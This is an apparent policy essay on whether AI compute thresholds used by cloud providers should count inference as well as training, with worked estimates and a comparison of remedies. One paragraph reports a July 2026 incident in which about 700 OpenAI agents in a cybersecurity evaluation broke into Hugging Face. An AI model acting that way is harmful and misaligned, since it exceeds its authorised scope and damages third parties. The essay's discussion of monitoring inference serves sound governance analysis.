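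*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, where generating rollouts usually takes most of the accelerators' time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rollouts, because o3 also reasons at length before it answers. Still, a rule based on pretraining alone would probably have treated the two models alike.

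AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system, shows more directly how inference can create an ability. As Ord describes it, two copies of the network play each other, and each runs the network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. The system plays far better with this search than the network could alone. The developers then train the network to predict the results of the search, which stores the good moves it found in the weights, and the improved network begins the next round. After 40 days, the system had an estimated Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks developers might improve language models in the same way, though he warns that progress could level off quickly.

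Distillation also passes on an ability that inference has brought out, so a developer that runs its own teacher model is using inference for development. But when a developer buys answers from another company's model, counting the seller's inference would draw attention to the seller instead of the developer.

AI systems that do research may weaken the premise the most. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research turns into better software:

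rate of progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI agents, and running them is inference. Research compute runs the experiments that test their ideas. If a company doubled its research labour by adding agents, progress would be 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. If it doubled its experiments instead, progress would be 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both would double the rate. The exponents are assumptions, but any model of this form attributes some of the progress to the agents' inference, which a count of weight updates would omit entirely.

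Estimates of how much AI already contributes to the acceleration of AI research differ widely. According to Tadepalli, the evaluation organisation METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50% after allowing for growth in Anthropic's research compute, and concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute. Outsiders cannot check METR's figure properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

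These cases support a narrower exclusion than the original argument does. The count should include inference for rollouts, a developer's own teacher models and its research agents, and leave out only serving.

### How many ordinary businesses a full count would affect

The burden on ordinary businesses depends mainly on the threshold. With H100s at 34% utilisation and $2 an hour, a customer would have to spend about $165 million in a year to reach 10^26 operations, more than most businesses are likely to spend on running AI. Reaching 10^25 operations would take $16.5 million, which a company with a successful application could spend on inference alone.

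*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds based on company size may cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. A total that includes serving would have much the same effect, because it rises with the number of users. It would also affect more businesses each year. If a company's serving grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's combined 8-bit chip capacity recently did, the company would go from 2 × 10^25 operations a year to 10^26 in about 20 months without developing anything.

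Whether these businesses would make the developers hard to find depends on what the provider does next. Suppose 50 customers exceed the threshold and five of them are building large models. If all 50 send the government the same reports, officials will spend nine-tenths of their reading time on companies that don't interest them. If the provider first asks all 50 what the computing is for, most of the other 45 should be able to answer quickly and leave the process. Answering still takes them some effort, but much less than continuous reporting would.

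### Training compute as a weaker guide to capability

A rule that leaves out inference has to rely on some measure of training, and training compute has become a poorer guide to which models are most capable. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the post points out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

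IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and said that relying only on a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

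In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended the opposite change for the EU, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. They wanted regulators with limited staff to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which requires raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. A regulator who wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

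Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slower rate, or in seven months at the faster one. A legislature would struggle to keep up with a rate near the upper estimate.

However, Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for a threshold on single models more than the case for one on a customer's total development compute. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. If a developer with similar proportions used 5 × 10^25 operations for its final runs, its development compute would be roughly 3 to 5 × 10^26, depending on how fully the experiments used the chips. Its models would fall below a threshold of 10^26 even though its total development compute was well above it. Kaplan still calls compute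 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Developers can also keep a model's training compute low by building on earlier work. *Beyond Training* summarises four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more inference than would normally be efficient. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could therefore have a small total under any counting rule, and a cloud provider could not identify it using tiers based on compute.

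Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Erben and colleagues reply that the EU does not rely on its threshold alone, since the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. Customer checks would need a similar backstop, such as a government power to require checks on a named customer whatever its compute total.

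### A total that customers cannot easily understate

The most practical argument for counting inference is that counting all compute is simple. A provider would need only its billing records, not a classifier or a declaration from the customer.

A full count of training and inference would also protect privacy, because a provider can add up accelerator-hours without seeing queries or collecting telemetry from inside customers' machines. According to *Beyond Training*, privacy problems are sharper for inference than for training, because monitoring individual queries reveals how people use a model.

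A full count is also difficult for customers to understate. A developer could describe its rollouts as serving, but it would still pay for the accelerators, and it would gain nothing by moving work from one category to another. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. A tier based on weight updates could similarly encourage developers to generate more rollouts and select from them.

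These are good reasons for a provider to start with the total, but they do not justify imposing a developer's duties on every customer above a threshold. The total is a very reliable measure of how much computing a customer bought, but a very poor measure of what the customer developed with it. A developer could also make its total look smaller by splitting its work across accounts with different providers.

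A full count could also discourage some useful inference. Many companies run a second model to check conversations for misuse, which also uses compute. A company close to the threshold could lower its total by running fewer of these checks. The effect would probably be small, but a regulator could avoid it by exempting such monitoring, though this would make the rule more complex.

### Risks from large deployments

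Some people would count inference because large deployments are risky in themselves. A model with 100 million users gives more people the opportunity to misuse it than a model with a thousand, and a fault in it affects more people. The California report lists as a weakness of training compute that it leaves out how companies distribute a model and how widely people adopt it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that training compute is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk, while usage statistics may be a good guide but are difficult to measure. A customer's inference total is a crude usage statistic that providers could collect fairly easily.

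Inference capacity also limits how many copies of a model a company can run at once. Ord considers this number important for governance because it affects how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready. For example, a model that could do the work of a skilled engineer would have a much larger effect if its owner could run a million copies rather than a thousand.

A high total is a poor warning sign of misuse, though, because misuse can require little compute. Barnett observes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of a few can run it. One machine with eight H100s, running all year at 34% utilisation, performs about 8.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. A criminal group using such a machine to plan cyberattacks would be in the lowest tier under any of the rules.

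An incident in July 2026 illustrates that compute totals are a poor measure of harm. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents joined the attack. That would be few simultaneous users for a commercial service, so the attack probably used a tiny share of OpenAI's compute. The attack also involved neither serving nor weight updates. McCandlish cites the incident as one that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone had left unregulated, but adding inference to a customer's total would not have singled it out either.

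High-volume serving is often harmless. A company that translates product descriptions or sorts customer emails could use as much compute as one whose chatbot gives dangerous advice. The person who misuses a large service is usually one of the cloud customer's users, and checking the customer's ownership and directors would not identify that person. *Beyond Training* notes that checking users' identities would also be hard, because they send huge numbers of small requests, often automatically, and can spread them over many accounts.

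The same work rates 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them commercially, but none would be adequate against a capable state that was deploying the model itself. Barnett thinks that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it. A tier that starts at thousands of accelerators would miss those clusters.

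Officials who want to reduce misuse would do better to base duties on which model a customer runs and who can use it. A high inference total could still be a reason to ask a company how it monitors its users and whom to contact in an emergency. Those questions suit a large deployment, but a request for an outline of the company's training plans does not.

### More computation per question

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more inference on each question. The model might reason for longer, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Some studies have found that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for combining the two, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

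effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. Ord rounds this to 10^27. The model would be below both the EU's and California's thresholds, but on some tasks it could match models far above them.

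The rule of thumb has limits. Extra inference helps most when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when a task takes people a long time. Many methods also reach a plateau, after which more computation adds nothing. These plateaus were already shifting to higher levels of compute when Ord wrote in early 2025, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

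This is a serious problem for thresholds on training compute, but adding inference to a customer's total would do little to solve it. The problem concerns the amount of inference used per question, which the total does not show. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and normally writes 1,000 tokens needs 2 × 10^14 operations for an ordinary answer. With 10,000 times as much inference, an answer takes 2 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 can perform in just under four hours at 15% utilisation. A laboratory could ask 1,000 such questions in a year and use only 2 × 10^21 operations, far below any tier, while a chatbot that gave 500 billion ordinary answers would reach 10^26.

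Including inference is more useful when a customer applies the extra computation to a great many tasks. Fifty million of the hard questions would also take 10^26 operations. Barnett similarly argues that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, people may be able to run it that way only on large clusters that governments already monitor. The most plausible case is a company with thousands of research agents working around the clock. Counting development compute would already include those agents when they work on AI, but not when they design chemicals or search for security flaws, so officials who worry about these uses have a reason to count more broadly.

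Ord is sceptical of adding inference to model thresholds because the result would depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. He considers this a different and more challenging kind of threshold. One fix he discusses would cover every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, as well as any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developer had trained it to benefit from large amounts of inference. He notes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. A cloud provider could not apply such a rule from telemetry, but it could ask large customers which models they run and how those models were trained.

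The 2024 paper on training thresholds, which Lennart Heim co-wrote, would count only pre-training. In later work, Erben, Heim and their co-authors would also count self-play. They leave out inference by later users of a model because the thresholds they discuss apply to developers, but they add that a combined count could be useful in some contexts. Customer checks may be one of those contexts, because a cloud provider can at least see how much computing each customer buys, while a developer often cannot see how much inference other companies run on its model.

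### Choosing a remedy by purpose

A regulator could apply one set of duties to the total, count only training, keep separate counts for development and serving, or use the total only to decide whom to question. Each option suits a different purpose, and mistakes under each would harm different people.

| Remedy | Purpose it suits | Likely mistake | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total with one set of duties | Controlling how much computing certain customers get | A business that only serves users faces a developer's duties | That business and its provider |
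| Training-only count | Finding large training runs | A developer that relies on rollouts or research agents stays below the threshold | The government and the public |
| Separate counts with different duties | Finding developers and supervising large deployments | A customer records development as serving | The public; honest customers also pay for records and audits |
| Total that only triggers questions | Finding developers with little data collection | A business answers unnecessary questions, or a developer gives false answers that the provider believes | The business in the first case, the public in the second |

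A single total for training and inference, with one set of duties, makes sense when the government cares about the quantity of computing. For example, officials who want to limit what a sanctioned company can do with rented chips do not need to know whether it uses them for training or inference. But if the government wants to find developers, the same rule mostly burdens companies that are not developers.

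Counting only training compute benefits businesses that serve models, since even an imperfect classifier would rarely place them in the higher tier. The public bears the risk of the classifier's mistakes, because the developers it misses face no extra checks. These are the developers that depend most on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and automated research, which now contribute much of the progress in AI.

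Separate counts would allow a regulator to match each duty to a risk. A company with high development compute might have to disclose its owners and plans to the government, while one with high serving compute might only have to show that it watches for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail how such counts could work. Its scheme is for AI companies that agree to slow development by moving compute from research to other uses, such as serving customers.

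Under their scheme, a company logs every job with the accelerator-hours it used, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and other details that depend on the kind of work. For inference, the log also records whether the output feeds into training. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses a mixture of AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs improve capabilities. It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company that has not slowed down:

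| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output that later feeds into training | 2% |
| Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The categories resolve several difficult cases. Rollouts, evaluations and internal coding agents count as internal inference, which the company divides by whether the work improves capabilities. User conversations that become training data are reported on a separate line, so a regulator can add them to development or leave them out. The company can report its misuse checks separately too, so the count gives it no reason to cut them.

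The scheme demands much more than a cloud provider could do alone. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot precisely define work that improves capabilities. They also argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, although extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A 6% error on a customer's total of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would be 0.09 × 10^26, enough to change the customer's tier only if the total were near the threshold. But the auditor would need access to the company's internal logs, which may be reasonable for a few leading developers but would be excessive for a company that only runs a popular application.

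Using the total only to trigger questions, as in the two-step rule, would limit such demands to the customers who warrant them. Company accounts could support a customer's answers. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), organisations already track their research and development spending for budgets and taxes, and can easily separate computing costs from labour costs. A company that claimed to be serving users, but told the tax authorities that most of its computing was for research, would need to explain the discrepancy.

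This remedy depends on customers answering honestly about rollouts and research agents, which a provider cannot easily check. A regulator could make false declarations an offence and require an audit when a customer has a very high total and gives little explanation for it. Some lies would still succeed and harm the public, but a training-only count would do more harm because the same developer could avoid scrutiny without lying.

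Questions are much less of a burden than full duties, so the threshold for asking them can be lower. Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to set it below 10^26, perhaps at 10^25 operations a year, to include developers that train efficiently or divide their work between two or three providers. Providers would then also question businesses that spend as little as $16.5 million a year on accelerators. Nobody has published how many cloud customers fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations a year, and a regulator would need that number from the providers before choosing a threshold.
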